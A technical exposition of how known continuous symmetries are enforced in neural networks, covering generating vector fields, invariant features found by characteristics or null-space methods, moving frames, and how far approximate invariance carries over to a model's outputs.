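# Building a known continuous symmetry into a neural network: invariant features, training penalties and how far approximate invariance generalises

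## Continuous symmetries, vector fields and invariant functions

A machine-learning model is invariant to a transformation when transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. A molecule's energy, for example, does not depend on its orientation, so a model that predicts energy from the positions of the atoms should give the same result after any rotation. An ordinary neural network computes with raw coordinates, which change when the molecule rotates, so its prediction generally changes too. Engineers who know the symmetry in advance can build it into the network or train the network towards it. Otto, Zolman and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Unified Framework to Enforce, Discover, and Promote Symmetry in Machine Learning* that models that exploit symmetry can work with less training data and fewer parameters.

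Rotation is a continuous symmetry because its parameter, the angle, can take any real value. A reflection in a line and a turn through one fixed angle, such as 90 degrees, have no such parameter. Shaw, Kunapuli and colleagues (2025) call these discrete symmetries in *Lie Group Symmetry Discovery and Enforcement Using Vector Fields*. A function that is invariant under rotation must give the same output for infinitely many angles, which nobody can check one by one. An idea that goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Sophus Lie replaces these infinitely many conditions with a single condition on a derivative.

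### Flows and orbits

Rotation of the plane about the origin by an angle t moves a point p = (x, y) to a new point Ψ(t, p), which has

horizontal coordinate x cos t − y sin t and vertical coordinate x sin t + y cos t.

Rotating by zero does nothing, so Ψ(0, p) = p for every point p. Rotating by t and then by s is the same as rotating by s + t, so Ψ(s, Ψ(t, p)) = Ψ(s + t, p). Any smooth family of transformations with these two properties is a flow, and t is its flow parameter. Sliding every point sideways, from (x, y) to (x + t, y), is also a flow.

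The orbit of a point is the set of all points the flow can reach from it. Under rotation, the orbit of (3, 4) is the circle of radius 5 about the origin, and the orbit of the origin is just the origin, since rotation doesn't move it. Two different orbits cannot share a point, since following the flow from that point would trace out both of them, so the orbits divide up the whole plane. The orbit space is the set of orbits, with each one counted as a single point. A circle about the origin is determined by its radius, so the orbit space of planar rotation is the half-line r ≥ 0, which has one dimension fewer than the plane.

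Invariant functions are constant on orbits, as Peter Olver puts it in the encyclopedia entry *Lie algebras and Lie groups*. For example, a rotation-invariant function of a point in the plane can depend only on the point's radius.

### The generating vector field

A vector field attaches an arrow to every point, and the arrows vary smoothly from place to place. The generating vector field of a flow attaches to each point the velocity with which the flow starts to move it. (Many authors say "infinitesimal generator" for the same object.) To find it, differentiate the flow with respect to t and set t = 0. For rotation:

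d/dt (x cos t − y sin t) = −x sin t − y cos t, which equals −y at t = 0;

d/dt (x sin t + y cos t) = x cos t − y sin t, which equals x at t = 0.

So the arrow at (x, y) is (−y, x). At (3, 4) it is (−4, 3), at right angles to the line from the origin, as one would expect of something about to move round a circle. The standard notation is

X = −y ∂x + x ∂y,

where ∂x and ∂y stand for the partial derivatives with respect to x and y. It looks odd to write an arrow as a sum of derivatives, but the notation earns its keep, because a vector field can also act on functions. Given a differentiable function f, define

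X(f) = −y ∂f/∂x + x ∂f/∂y.

This is a directional derivative, the rate at which f changes as the point begins to move along its arrow. In n dimensions, we still multiply each component of the arrow by the matching partial derivative and add the products. When the symmetry acts linearly, so that the arrow at x is Ax for some matrix A, *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (2026) writes this as ∇f(x)·Ax, where ∇f is the gradient of f. For planar rotation, A has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).

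We can also recover a flow from its vector field by solving differential equations. For example, solving dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x from a given starting point gives the rotation formula. Shaw and colleagues note that this is usually harder than finding the field from the flow, which only requires differentiation. For some fields, the solution exists only for a finite time, so the flow is only local.

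### Why a vanishing derivative means invariance

Follow a point p along the flow and watch the value of f. The rate of change is

d/dt f(Ψ(t, p)) = X(f)(Ψ(t, p)).

The identity follows from the chain rule, which makes the left-hand side the gradient of f at the current position multiplied by the current velocity. By the addition rule for flows, the motion from time t onwards is the same as motion starting at Ψ(t, p), so the current velocity is the vector that X assigns to that position. Walcher (2019), in *Symmetries of Ordinary Differential Equations*, uses the identity to motivate the definition of X(f).

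If X(f) = 0 at every point, the right-hand side is zero for every t, so f(Ψ(t, p)) keeps its starting value f(p) and f is invariant. Conversely, if f is invariant, the left-hand side is zero for every t and p, and setting t = 0 gives X(f)(p) = 0. The two conditions are therefore equivalent, and a function that meets them is called X-invariant. Wang, Cockayne and Oates (2019), in *A Role for Symmetry in the Bayesian Solution of Differential Equations*, state this equivalence as a theorem for differentiable functions. The theorem is useful because it replaces a condition at every angle with a single differential equation in f.

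Two functions show the test at work. For f = x² + y²,

X(f) = −y · 2x + x · 2y = 0

at every point. For g = x + y²,

X(g) = −y · 1 + x · 2y = y(2x − 1),

which is 20 at the point (3, 4). Rotating (3, 4) by a hundredth of a radian moves it to about (2.960, 4.030). There f is still 25, while g has gone from 19 to 19.199, very nearly the increase of 0.01 × 20 that the derivative predicts. A full quarter turn takes the point to (−4, 3), where f is again 25 and g is down to 5.

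For g to be invariant, X(g) must be zero at every point. At (1, 0) it is zero, and a quarter turn from there leads to (0, 1), where g is 1, as it is at (1, 0). Checking only that point and that angle would wrongly suggest that g is invariant. A half turn leads to (−1, 0), where g is −1, so g is not invariant.

### Reflections and other discrete symmetries

The derivative test covers only transformations that can be reached continuously from the identity, the transformation that does nothing. A group of transformations may consist of several disconnected pieces. For example, the rotations and reflections of n-dimensional space form two, the matrices with determinant 1 and those with determinant −1. Otto and colleagues state that, in general, vanishing derivatives along the generating fields establish invariance for the piece containing the identity, and that one element of each remaining piece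 must be checked directly. One is enough because every other element of that piece differs from it by a transformation that the derivatives already cover.

With a single point in the plane the gap does no harm, since a function of the radius is unchanged by reflection too. With two points that rotate together it shows. Take the signed area x₁y₂ − x₂y₁. Its derivative along the joint rotation field is

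−y₁y₂ − x₁x₂ + y₂y₁ + x₂x₁ = 0,

so it is invariant to rotation. For the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) it equals 1. Reflect both points in the horizontal axis and it equals −1. Whether that is a defect depends on the job: a chemist who needs to tell a molecule from its mirror image will want exactly this behaviour.

A function can also fail the test even though it has a discrete symmetry. The function x²y² is unchanged by a quarter turn, but its derivative along X is 2xy(x² − y²), which is −168 at (3, 4). Discrete symmetries don't need the derivative, because we can apply the transformation and check whether the function changes. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) uses the sign flip as its example: the absolute value satisfies |−c| − |c| = 0, but the function c does not pass the same check. When repeating one transformation produces the whole group, checking that transformation is enough,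 as *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) proves for linear maps.

### Different fields with the same invariant functions

More than one vector field can describe the same symmetry. Let h be a function that is never zero, and let hX be the field whose arrow at each point is h times the arrow of X. Then (hX)(f) = h · X(f), which is zero exactly where X(f) is zero, so X and hX have the same invariant functions.

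Shaw and colleagues work through the case h = 1/y on the upper half of the plane, where y > 0. The rotation field becomes −∂x + (x/y) ∂y, and its flow is

Φ(t, (x, y)) = (x − t, √(y² + 2tx − t²)).

Squaring and adding the two coordinates of this flow gives x² + y² again. For example, the point (3, 4) reaches (2, √21) at t = 1, and 4 + 21 = 25. It follows the same circle as under rotation, but with constant horizontal speed. At t = 8 it reaches (−5, 0), where 1/y is undefined and the flow stops, so this field covers only an arc of the circle. Walcher uses the same idea to prove the general result that multiplying a field by a function without zeros changes the speed along each orbit but not the orbit itself.

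Vector fields can also be combined using functions as coefficients. Rotations of three-dimensional space have three generating fields, one for each coordinate plane. Shaw and colleagues show that the field for the (x, z) plane is z/y times the field for the (x, y) plane plus x/y times the field for the (y, z) plane. A function that passes the test for those two fields therefore passes it for the third wherever y is not zero, and by continuity where y is zero.

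All of these fields give the same invariant features, but the choice among them matters when measuring how far a function f is from invariance. When X(f) is not zero, its size scales with h, and there is no neutral choice of h.

### Ways of making a network invariant

Otto and colleagues separate three tasks: enforcing a known symmetry, discovering a symmetry in data, and promoting as much symmetry as the data support. Enforcement takes X as given and assumes that the problem has the symmetry, an assumption that can fail. A handwritten 6 becomes a 9 when rotated far enough, so a digit classifier with full rotation invariance will confuse the two. This kind of invariance also differs from the "invariance across environments" studied in domain generalisation, which seeks a relation between inputs and labels that stays the same across several sources of data and need not involve any transformation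 of the input.

One of five common ways to enforce a known symmetry is to feed the network only invariant inputs, meaning features that X annihilates. *Interpretable Discovery of One-parameter Subgroups* (2025) develops a variant that replaces each input with a chosen representative of its orbit. This variant has to leave out inputs that have no well-defined representative, such as the origin under planar rotation, which has no direction to align.

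Another way is to constrain the layers, as convolutional networks do for translation. Shifting the image shifts each layer's output correspondingly, and pooling over all positions at the end makes the result invariant.

Orbit averaging leaves the network as it is and averages its output over the orbit of the input. For planar rotation the orbit average of f is

(1/2π) ∫ f(Ψ(t, p)) dt, with t running from 0 to 2π.

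Averaging g = x + y² over rotations gives (x² + y²)/2, because x averages to zero round a circle and y² averages to half the squared radius. The result is 12.5 at (3, 4) and everywhere else on the circle of radius 5. However, this method requires integrating over the group, which Otto and colleagues call prohibitive for the symmetries of classical mechanics. Those symmetries have ten parameters and an unbounded range.

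Data augmentation is the easiest option to set up. The network trains on randomly transformed copies of the data, with the labels unchanged, and learns the symmetry from these examples. The last option, an invariance penalty, adds to the training loss a term that grows with the change in the network's output along X.

Soundness and completeness help to compare these methods. A construction is sound if every function it can produce is invariant, and complete if it can produce, or approximate arbitrarily closely, every invariant function in a stated class. Neither property is very useful alone, since a model that always outputs zero is sound and an unconstrained network is, for practical purposes, complete. Exact orbit averaging of a sufficiently flexible network has both, because averaging leaves an invariant function unchanged.

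A network with invariant inputs is sound whatever its weights, because every point on an orbit gives it the same inputs and therefore the same output. Completeness depends on the choice of features. For rotation about the z-axis in three-dimensional space, a network whose only input is x² + y² is sound, but it cannot represent the function z, which is also invariant. Adding z as a second feature fixes this. *Constructing 3D Rotational Invariance and Equivariance with Symmetric Tensor Networks* (2025) gives a construction with both properties for rotations of space. An ordinary network applied to a suitable set of exactly invariant features is exactly invariant, and such networks can approximate any continuous rotation-invariant function.

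The invariance penalty, by contrast, excludes no invariant function, since every such function satisfies X(f) = 0 and incurs no penalty. It is therefore as complete as the network it is applied to. But it is not sound, because training balances the penalty against the fit to the data, and the trained network may still change along the orbits by an amount that its architecture does not limit.

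## Constructing features that the vector field annihilates

A network with invariant inputs needs functions h that satisfy X(h) = 0. Write the generating vector field in n dimensions as X = α₁ ∂x₁ + … + αₙ ∂xₙ. The condition then reads

α₁ ∂h/∂x₁ + … + αₙ ∂h/∂xₙ = 0,

a linear partial differential equation in which the α's are known and h is not. Constants always solve it, but they carry no information about the input, so the work lies in finding solutions that vary.

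### Solving the equation by hand

The method of characteristics replaces the partial differential equation with ordinary differential equations. Any solution h is constant along the curves that follow X, which satisfy dxᵢ/dt = αᵢ for each coordinate. Dividing one of these equations by another eliminates t, and integrating the result gives a constant of integration that, written in terms of the coordinates, is an invariant.

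For rotation about the z-axis, the equations are dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x and dz/dt = 0. The last equation makes z constant. Dividing the second by the first gives dy/dx = −x/y, or x dx + y dy = 0, which integrates to x² + y² = constant. The features are therefore x² + y² and z.

No third independent feature exists. *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues, 2026) derives the number of independent invariants from the flow-box theorem. Near any point where the field is not zero, there are coordinates in which it points along the first axis at unit speed. The other n − 1 coordinates do not change along the flow, so they are invariants, and every other invariant near that point is a function of them. The first coordinate, θ, grows at unit rate along the flow, so it solves X(θ) = 1 instead of X(h) = 0. It is the flow parameter written as a function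 of position, and for rotation it is the polar angle.

When a symmetry has several generating fields, the same steps apply to one field after another. To cover all rotations of space, add the field −z ∂y + y ∂z. The first field has already reduced h to a function F(s, z) with s = x² + y². Applying the second field to F gives

y (∂F/∂z − 2z ∂F/∂s) = 0,

whose characteristic curves satisfy ds/dz = −2z. Integrating gives s + z² = constant, so only x² + y² + z² remains.

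The method also works for fields that are not rotations. Shaw and colleagues use the following one in a regression experiment:

X = (x²y − y³) ∂x + (2x³ − xy²) ∂y.

Dividing the two characteristic equations and clearing the fraction gives

(2x³ − xy²) dx + (y³ − x²y) dy = 0.

The left-hand side is the total differential of x⁴/2 − x²y²/2 + y⁴/4, so that quantity is invariant. Multiplying by 4 removes the fractions and gives f = 2x⁴ − 2x²y² + y⁴.

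There is a quicker way to see why f is invariant. In mechanics, a function f of two variables (usually an energy) generates a motion that conserves it. The field of that motion is the Hamiltonian field of f, which is −f_y ∂x + f_x ∂y up to a choice of sign, with subscripts for partial derivatives. Here f_x = 8x³ − 4xy² and f_y = −4x²y + 4y³, so the Hamiltonian field is

(4x²y − 4y³) ∂x + (8x³ − 4xy²) ∂y,

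which is exactly 4X. Hence X(f) = ¼(−f_y f_x + f_x f_y) = 0. At the point (1, 2), for instance, the arrow of X is (−6, −2) and the gradient of f is (−8, 24), and their product is 48 − 48 = 0.

Every other invariant of this field is a function of f. X is zero only at the origin, and everywhere else the gradient of any invariant must be perpendicular to X. In the plane, all vectors perpendicular to X are parallel, so the gradients of f and another invariant h are parallel, and h cannot vary independently of f.

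This argument is local, but it extends to the whole plane because each level set of f is a single orbit. Since f = x⁴ + (x² − y²)², it is positive away from the origin. Multiplying a point by a factor s multiplies f by s⁴, so for each positive c, every ray from the origin meets the level set f = c exactly once. The level set is therefore one closed curve. The curve f = 1, for example, passes through (0.84, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The flow never stops on these curves, so it runs all the way round each one. An invariant function is constant on each curve, so it is a function of f, and a network for this symmetry needs only f as input.

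Solving the characteristic equation by hand fails when the integrals have no closed form, which is the usual case for complicated fields. It can also produce a feature that is defined on only part of the input space. For example, the field x ∂x + y ∂y, which stretches the plane away from the origin, has characteristic equation dy/dx = y/x and invariant y/x. This invariant is undefined on the line x = 0. Every continuous invariant on the whole plane is constant, because each orbit is a ray that starts arbitrarily close to the origin, so the invariant must have the same value along the ray as at the origin.

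### Solving the equation as a null-space problem

Shaw, Magner and Moon (2024), in *Symmetry Discovery Beyond Affine Transformations*, replace the integration with linear algebra. They choose a library of functions φ₁, …, φₘ, usually monomials, and look for an invariant of the form h = v₁φ₁ + … + vₘφₘ. Since X acts linearly, X(h) = v₁X(φ₁) + … + vₘX(φₘ), and setting this to zero gives linear equations for the coefficients.

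For planar rotation, take the six monomials of degree up to 2. The field sends

- 1 to 0, x to −y and y to x;
- x² to −2xy, xy to x² − y² and y² to 2xy.

If h = a + bx + cy + dx² + exy + ky², then

X(h) = cx − by + ex² + 2(k − d)xy − ey².

This is zero everywhere only if b = c = e = 0 and d = k. The solutions are the linear combinations of 1 and x² + y², so the null space has dimension two and contains one useful feature.

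When the field is known only at sample points, the same calculation is numerical. Each point gives a row containing the values of X(φ₁), …, X(φₘ) there. For the library above, the point (3, 4) gives the row (0, −4, 3, −24, −7, 24), whose dot product with the coefficients (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) of x² + y² is zero. Stacking the rows gives a matrix M₂, and Shaw and colleagues find the coefficient vector v that minimises the size of M₂v, holding the length of v at 1 to rule out the trivial solution v = 0.

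Enlarging the library to degree 4 adds nine monomials and one solution, x⁴ + 2x²y² + y⁴. This equals (x² + y²)², so it gives the network no information beyond x² + y². It is linearly independent of 1 and x² + y² but not functionally independent of them, so the dimension of the null space overstates the number of functionally independent features. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of x and x², whose coefficient vectors are orthogonal even though x² is a function of x.

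The dependence shows up in the gradients. The gradient of (x² + y²)² is 2(x² + y²) times the gradient of x² + y², so the two are parallel everywhere. In general, one can count the independent solutions by placing all their gradients in a matrix and computing its rank at a few random points. For rotation about the z-axis and monomials up to degree 2, the solutions are 1, z, z² and x² + y². Their gradients have rank 2 at a typical point, which matches the two features found by hand.

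A numerical solver may return any basis of the null space. With r² = x² + y², it might return r⁴ − r² instead of r². That function is invariant, but it is zero both at the origin and on the unit circle, so on its own it does not distinguish those two orbits. Keeping several solutions, or simplifying them by hand, is safer than keeping only the first non-constant one.

The choice of library matters most. The stretching field x ∂x + y ∂y multiplies a monomial of degree d by d, so a polynomial library of any size returns only constants. The invariant y/x appears only if the library contains ratios. For the quartic field above, a library that stops at degree 3 also returns only constants. Raising the degree makes the library very large in high dimensions. There are 15 monomials of degree up to 4 in two variables, 1,001 in ten and 46,376 in thirty.

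The location of the sample points also matters. Suppose they all lie on the unit circle and the library includes cubic terms. The function x(x² + y² − 1) has X-derivative −y(x² + y² − 1), which is zero at every sample, so the solver accepts it even though it is not invariant off the circle. If the field is known as a formula, one can avoid this problem by setting the coefficients of the polynomial X(h) to zero directly, as in the rotation example.

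The experiments in the 2024 paper offer only limited evidence that such features help prediction. In the one regression test, Shaw and colleagues drew 2,000 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution and trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Its test R² (the share of the target's variance that the model explains) was 0.5965 on the raw coordinates and 0.9965 after they replaced the coordinates with an estimated invariant and the polar angle. But the target depends only on y/x, and so only on the angle, which is the flow parameter and changes along every orbit. The invariant is essentially the radius, which gives no information about the target. The test therefore shows that coordinates adapted to a symmetry can help, but the improvement does not come from invariance.

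In another experiment, Shaw and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise Adelie penguins from two bill measurements and estimated a function that is nearly constant wherever the predicted probability is constant. They suggest replacing the two measurements with this function as a single input, but do not report the accuracy of a model that does so.

### Constraining the model instead of its inputs

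Otto and colleagues apply the same linear algebra to the predictor. For a fixed field X, the map from a function F to X(F) is linear, so invariance is a set of linear constraints on F. If the predictor is a weighted sum of library functions, the constraints apply directly to its weights. For example, a quadratic regression in the plane has six coefficients. Requiring rotation invariance confines them to the null space computed above, which leaves only a constant and the coefficient of x² + y² to fit.

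If a symmetry has several vector fields, F must satisfy one constraint for each and pass the check described earlier on each disconnected piece of the group. Otto and colleagues prove that the constraints for a generating set of fields are enough, and this set can be smaller than the full list. If X(F) = 0 and Y(F) = 0, then X(Y(F)) − Y(X(F)) = 0 as well, and this combination is the action of a vector field, the Lie bracket of X and Y. For rotations of space, the bracket of two of the three fields is the third up to sign, so the constraints for two of them are enough.

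A deep network is not linear in its weights, so this approach constrains one layer at a time. Suppose that the symmetry acts on the values entering a layer through a matrix generator M, and on the values leaving it through a matrix generator N. Otto and colleagues show that the layer Wx + b respects the symmetry when

NW = WM and Nb = 0,

which recovers constraints that Finzi and colleagues derived in 2021. For a planar point, M is the matrix J with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).

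For the layer's outputs to be invariant, N must be 0, so the condition becomes WJ = 0. Since J is invertible, W must be zero. A linear layer therefore cannot extract anything invariant from a single planar point, as expected, since the simplest invariant is quadratic.

Alternatively, the layer's outputs can rotate together with its inputs, a property called equivariance. Then N = J, and WJ = JW forces W to have rows (a, −b) and (b, a), so W has two free numbers instead of four, and the bias is zero. The activation functions between the layers must also be equivariant. Multiplying each vector by a function of its length is equivariant, but applying the usual activation to each coordinate separately is not. The network converts its rotating vectors into invariant numbers only at the end, for example by taking their lengths.

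Constraining layers and choosing features by hand both hard-wire the invariance. Constraining layers does not require finding the invariants in advance, but the symmetry must act on the layers through matrices, whereas the feature approach also handles fields such as the quartic one. The convex symmetry penalty of Otto and colleagues also relies on the constraints being linear.

### Moving every input to a standard position

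Another way to construct invariants is to replace each input with a chosen representative of its orbit and use the representative's coordinates as features. Many machine-learning papers call this canonicalisation. The older mathematical version is the method of moving frames, which *Differential Invariants for SE(2)-Equivariant Networks* (Sangalli, Blusseau and colleagues, 2022) uses to build a network for images.

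A moving frame is a rule ρ that assigns to each input z the transformation carrying z to its standard position. To define it, choose a cross-section, a set that meets each orbit once, by fixing as many coordinates as the symmetry has parameters. If the input first moves by a transformation g, the rule must undo g and then do what it did before, so ρ(g·z) = ρ(z)g⁻¹. Then

ρ(g·z)·(g·z) = ρ(z)g⁻¹·g·z = ρ(z)·z.

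Any function F therefore becomes invariant when applied to ρ(z)·z instead of z. Unlike the previous methods, this one requires no equation for h, only the transformation that moves z onto the cross-section.

Take two points in the plane that rotate together, and choose the cross-section in which the first lies on the positive horizontal axis. Rotating both points there leaves three numbers: the length r₁ of the first point and the two new coordinates of the second,

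(x₁x₂ + y₁y₂)/r₁ and (x₁y₂ − y₁x₂)/r₁.

For the points (3, 4) and (1, 2), the three features are 5, 11/5 = 2.2 and 2/5 = 0.4. The numerators 11 and 2 are the dot product and the signed area of the parallelogram the points span, so the construction produces the familiar invariants without integration.

The method fails where the transformation to the cross-section is not unique. If the first point is at the origin, every rotation leaves it there, so nothing determines how to rotate the second point. Small movements of the first point near the origin can also reverse the signs of the last two features. With the first point at (0.001, 0) and the second at (1, 2), the second stays at (1, 2), but moving the first point to (−0.001, 0) sends the second to (−1, −2). Multiplying the last two features by r₁ gives the dot product and signed area, which are continuous. However, all three features are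 then zero whenever the first point is at the origin, wherever the second one is.

Sangalli and colleagues state that a moving frame exists when the symmetry acts freely (only the identity leaves any point fixed) and regularly (a technical condition on how the orbits fit together). Rotations and translations of an image do not act freely on a single pixel's position and brightness u, because a rotation about the pixel leaves both unchanged. Sangalli and colleagues therefore add the image's derivatives at the pixel to the data. A rotation turns the brightness gradient, so they can rotate each neighbourhood until its gradient points along the horizontal axis. The resulting features include the brightness, the length of the gradient, and the second derivatives along and across the gradient.

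These features are undefined where the gradient is zero, as in a patch of constant brightness. Sangalli and colleagues multiply them by the gradient's length, the same fix as for r₁ above, so that they have limits there.

On a standard set of randomly rotated handwritten digits, their network had a test error of 1.62% with about 11,000 parameters. A conventional convolutional network with 22,000 parameters had an error of 5.03%, while the best competing design, which also used data augmentation, reached 0.682%. When Sangalli and colleagues trained on upright digits and tested on rotated ones, their network's error rose to 2.49% and the conventional network's to 67.9%. An exactly invariant network should perform about equally well in the two settings, because the rotated training set consists of rotated copies of the upright digits. The rise from 1.62% to 2.49% therefore gives a rough idea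 of how much error the pixel grid adds, since a rotated digital image only approximates the original.

García-Castellanos, Wessels and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Eikonal Neural Networks*, handle symmetries that do not act freely in another way. They add to the input points p₁, …, pₘ a pose g, an element of the symmetry group that moves with the points. Only the identity leaves g fixed, so the enlarged action is free, and the standard position is the one in which g becomes the identity. They prove that the resulting features, g⁻¹·p₁, …, g⁻¹·pₘ, form a complete set of functionally independent invariants. These features stay the same when the points and the pose move together but change when only the points move, so the construction suits models that store a learned pose alongside the data and does not by itself produce invariant features of the points alone.

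*Interpretable Discovery of One-parameter Subgroups* uses orbit representatives to treat three families of linear symmetries. Its layer applies an invertible matrix to the input and splits the result into two-dimensional blocks (a, b), each moving at its own rate λ. It reads the flow parameter t₀ off the first block and moves all the other blocks back by t₀.

| Family | Motion of a block (a, b) in time t | How the first block gives t₀ | Excluded first blocks |
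|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic | rotation through the angle λt | λ₁t₀ is the angle of (a, b) | a = b = 0 |
| Hyperbolic | (a cosh λt + b sinh λt, a sinh λt + b cosh λt) | tanh λ₁t₀ is b/a, or a/b if b is larger in size | a = b or a = −b |
| Parabolic | (a + λtb, b) | λ₁t₀ = a/b | b = 0 |

For a parabolic symmetry with both rates equal to 1, the blocks (3, 2) and (5, 4) give t₀ = 1.5, and moving the second block back by t₀ gives (5 − 1.5 × 4, 4) = (−1, 4). If the input first moves by t = 1, the blocks become (5, 2) and (9, 4), t₀ becomes 2.5, and moving the second block back again gives (−1, 4).

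The excluded inputs have zero volume, so random data will almost never include one, but inputs close to them still cause difficulties. For example, a first block of (3, 0.01) gives t₀ = 300, and the layer then shifts the second block by 300 times that block's lower coordinate.

The elliptic layer can also fail to be invariant when the blocks rotate at different rates, because the angle of the first block determines t₀ only up to multiples of 2π/λ₁. With rates 2 and 1, the first block makes a full turn while the second makes half a turn. The layer then computes the same t₀ as before, but the second block has changed sign, so two points on one orbit receive different features. Invariance requires λ₁ to divide all the other rates. Reordering the blocks fixes the case of rates 2 and 1, but no order works for rates 2 and 3. The paper's synthetic target built from phase differences has a first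 rate of 1, which avoids the problem.

*Interpretable Discovery of One-parameter Subgroups* fixes the family of the symmetry in its experiments, and training finds the matrix and the rates. In distinguishing top-quark jets from other particle jets, it reports an accuracy of 84.4% for the hyperbolic layer and 83.0% for the elliptic one. Augerino, which learns which random transformations to apply to the data, reached 74.9%. These methods must discover the symmetry, so the results do not show how canonicalisation compares with other ways of using a symmetry that is already known.

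### Training a network to be the invariant

When no formula or library is at hand, a neural network can play the part of h. Adriazola and colleagues do this to find conserved quantities of dynamical systems, which are the invariants of the field that drives the motion. They compute the network's gradient by automatic differentiation and minimise, averaged over sample points, the squared cosine of the angle between that gradient and the field:

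(X(h))² / (‖X‖² ‖∇h‖²).

The loss is zero where the vector field is tangent to a level set of h. The function g = x + y² is not invariant under planar rotation. At (3, 4), its gradient is (1, 8) and the rotation field is (−4, 3), so the loss is 20²/(25 × 65), or about 0.25.

If we didn't divide by the lengths, replacing h with h/100 would cut the loss by a factor of 10,000, and training could reduce the loss by flattening the network into a constant. The division also makes the loss the same for X and for any field that follows the same orbits at a different speed.

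After one network has learned an invariant h₁, training a second in the same way tends to produce h₁ again in another form. Any function F(h₁) has gradient F′(h₁)∇h₁, which is parallel to ∇h₁ and therefore also perpendicular to the vector field. So h₁, h₁² and √h₁ all have zero loss, and the loss does not favour a gradient in a new direction. An invariant that was easy for the first network to fit is also likely to be easy for the second.

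Adriazola and colleagues prevent this with neural deflation. They hold the earlier networks fixed, scale the new network's gradient to unit length, and compute the squared length of its component perpendicular to all the earlier gradients. They then divide the loss by this number, which is 1 if the new gradient is perpendicular to all the earlier ones and 0 if it lies in their span. For rotation about the z-axis with h₁ = x² + y², a second network that learned √h₁ would have an infinite loss, while one that learned z would have a loss of zero.

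The combination z + x² + y² is also a valid second feature, with zero loss if it is exact. But at (3, 4, 0), the part of its unit gradient perpendicular to the first feature's gradient has squared length 1/101, and dividing by that magnifies any small error 101 times. Training therefore favours new features whose gradients are nearly perpendicular to those of the old features, which also makes the new features more useful as separate inputs.

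To test the method, Adriazola and colleagues trained on square boxes of increasing size centred at (2, 0). For the stretching field x ∂x + y ∂y, the loss stayed small with a half-width of 1.5 or 1.9. At 2.1, the box contained the origin and a region of high loss appeared there, as the earlier argument about rays predicts. For planar rotation, the loss stayed small at every size because x² + y² is smooth at the origin, even though the field is zero there.

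The test illustrates how a small average loss can hide a small region where the feature fails, so Adriazola and colleagues also inspect the largest value of the loss and its value point by point. Even then, the trained network is an approximate invariant, checked only at the sampled points.

### Exact and estimated features

The chain rule shows how the quality of the features carries over to the model. If a network F takes the features h₁, …, hₖ as its inputs, then

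X(F(h₁, …, hₖ)) = ∂F/∂h₁ · X(h₁) + … + ∂F/∂hₖ · X(hₖ).

When every X(hᵢ) is exactly zero, the sum is zero whatever the weights of F, so F is invariant. The same holds for models without derivatives, such as random forests. When the features are estimated, each X(hᵢ) is small, and the sum multiplies it by F's sensitivity to that feature, which the construction does not limit.

An example from the 2024 paper gives a sense of scale. Shaw and colleagues sampled points on a circle, estimated the field of its rotational symmetry, and from that field estimated the invariant

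h = −0.0088x − 0.0886y + 0.7392x² − 0.0185xy + 0.6673y².

This resembles a multiple of x² + y², but it varies around the unit circle, from 0.730 at (1, 0) to 0.579 at (0, 1), 0.748 at (−1, 0) and 0.756 at (0, −1). If the downstream network has a slope of 10 in this range, its output changes by about 1.8 as the input moves from (0, 1) to (0, −1), although the two points lie on the same orbit.

This error is avoidable for a known field, since one can compute the null space exactly, or evaluate X(h) at fresh points and reject a poor feature. An estimated field brings a different error, because features that are exactly invariant to it are invariant to the wrong symmetry. Shaw and colleagues (2025) bound the effect of this error when the estimated field annihilates an estimate of the true function that is accurate to within ε everywhere. They conclude that following the estimated flow for a time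 t changes the true function by at most λεt, where λ is a constant of the field.

Their proof assumes that λ bounds the effect of the field on every smooth function. Only the zero field meets this condition, because a function with tiny values can have arbitrarily steep slopes. The argument still works under the weaker assumption that the error (the true function minus its estimate) has a derivative along the estimated field of at most δ in size, and the drift is then at most δt. The estimate must therefore be close to the true function in slope as well as in value.

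The field that Shaw and colleagues estimated from the circle is

(−0.0066x + 0.7047y) ∂x + (−0.7095x + 0.0038y) ∂y,

which is nearly a rotation. The coefficients −0.0066 and 0.0038 do not quite cancel, so each point returns from a full turn about 1.2% closer to the origin. The orbits are slow spirals instead of circles. Every spiral ends at the origin, so by the argument used for the stretching field, the only continuous functions that this field annihilates on the whole plane are constants. The estimated h can only be an approximate solution, and a larger library or a longer optimisation would not produce an exact one that varies.

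## When invariant features capture every invariant function

A network whose inputs are exact invariant features is always invariant. It can represent every invariant function only if those features distinguish any two inputs that some invariant function distinguishes. Near a typical point, the only requirement is having enough independent features, and a theorem gives the number. Over a whole input space, the requirement also depends on how the orbits fit together, and the number of features needed can be higher or lower than the local number.

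### The local count

For a single field, the flow-box theorem gives n − 1 invariants near any point where the field is not zero. *Operator-Guided Invariance Learning for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and Lan, 2026) states the Frobenius theorem, which extends this to several fields. Suppose that K fields are linearly independent at every point near p, and that the Lie bracket of any two of them is a linear combination of the K fields, whose coefficients may be functions. Then n − K functionally independent invariants exist near p, and every other invariant near p is a function of them.

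The proof straightens one field at a time. We choose coordinates y₁, …, yₙ in which the first field is ∂/∂y₁, then subtract from each of the other fields the multiple of the first that cancels its y₁ component. This gives fields Y₂, …, Y_K. An invariant cannot depend on y₁, and the Y's must annihilate it. The bracket of ∂/∂y₁ with Yⱼ is the derivative of Yⱼ's components with respect to y₁, so it has no y₁ component either, and by the bracket condition it is a combination of the Y's alone. Moving along y₁ therefore only mixes the Y's among themselves, so if they annihilate a function of y₂, …, yₙ on the slice y₁ = 0, they annihilate it for every y₁. This leaves the same problem on the slice, with K − 1 fields in n − 1 dimensions. After K rounds no fields are left, and the n − K remaining coordinates are the invariants.

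Without the bracket condition, the count of independent invariants comes out too high. The fields ∂x and ∂y + x ∂z in three dimensions are an example. If ∂f/∂x = 0, then f does not depend on x, so ∂f/∂y + x ∂f/∂z can be zero for every x only if both derivatives are zero. Only constants are therefore invariant, although subtracting the number of fields from the dimension gives 3 − 2 = 1. The bracket of the two fields is ∂z, a third independent direction, and including it gives the correct count, 3 − 3 = 0.

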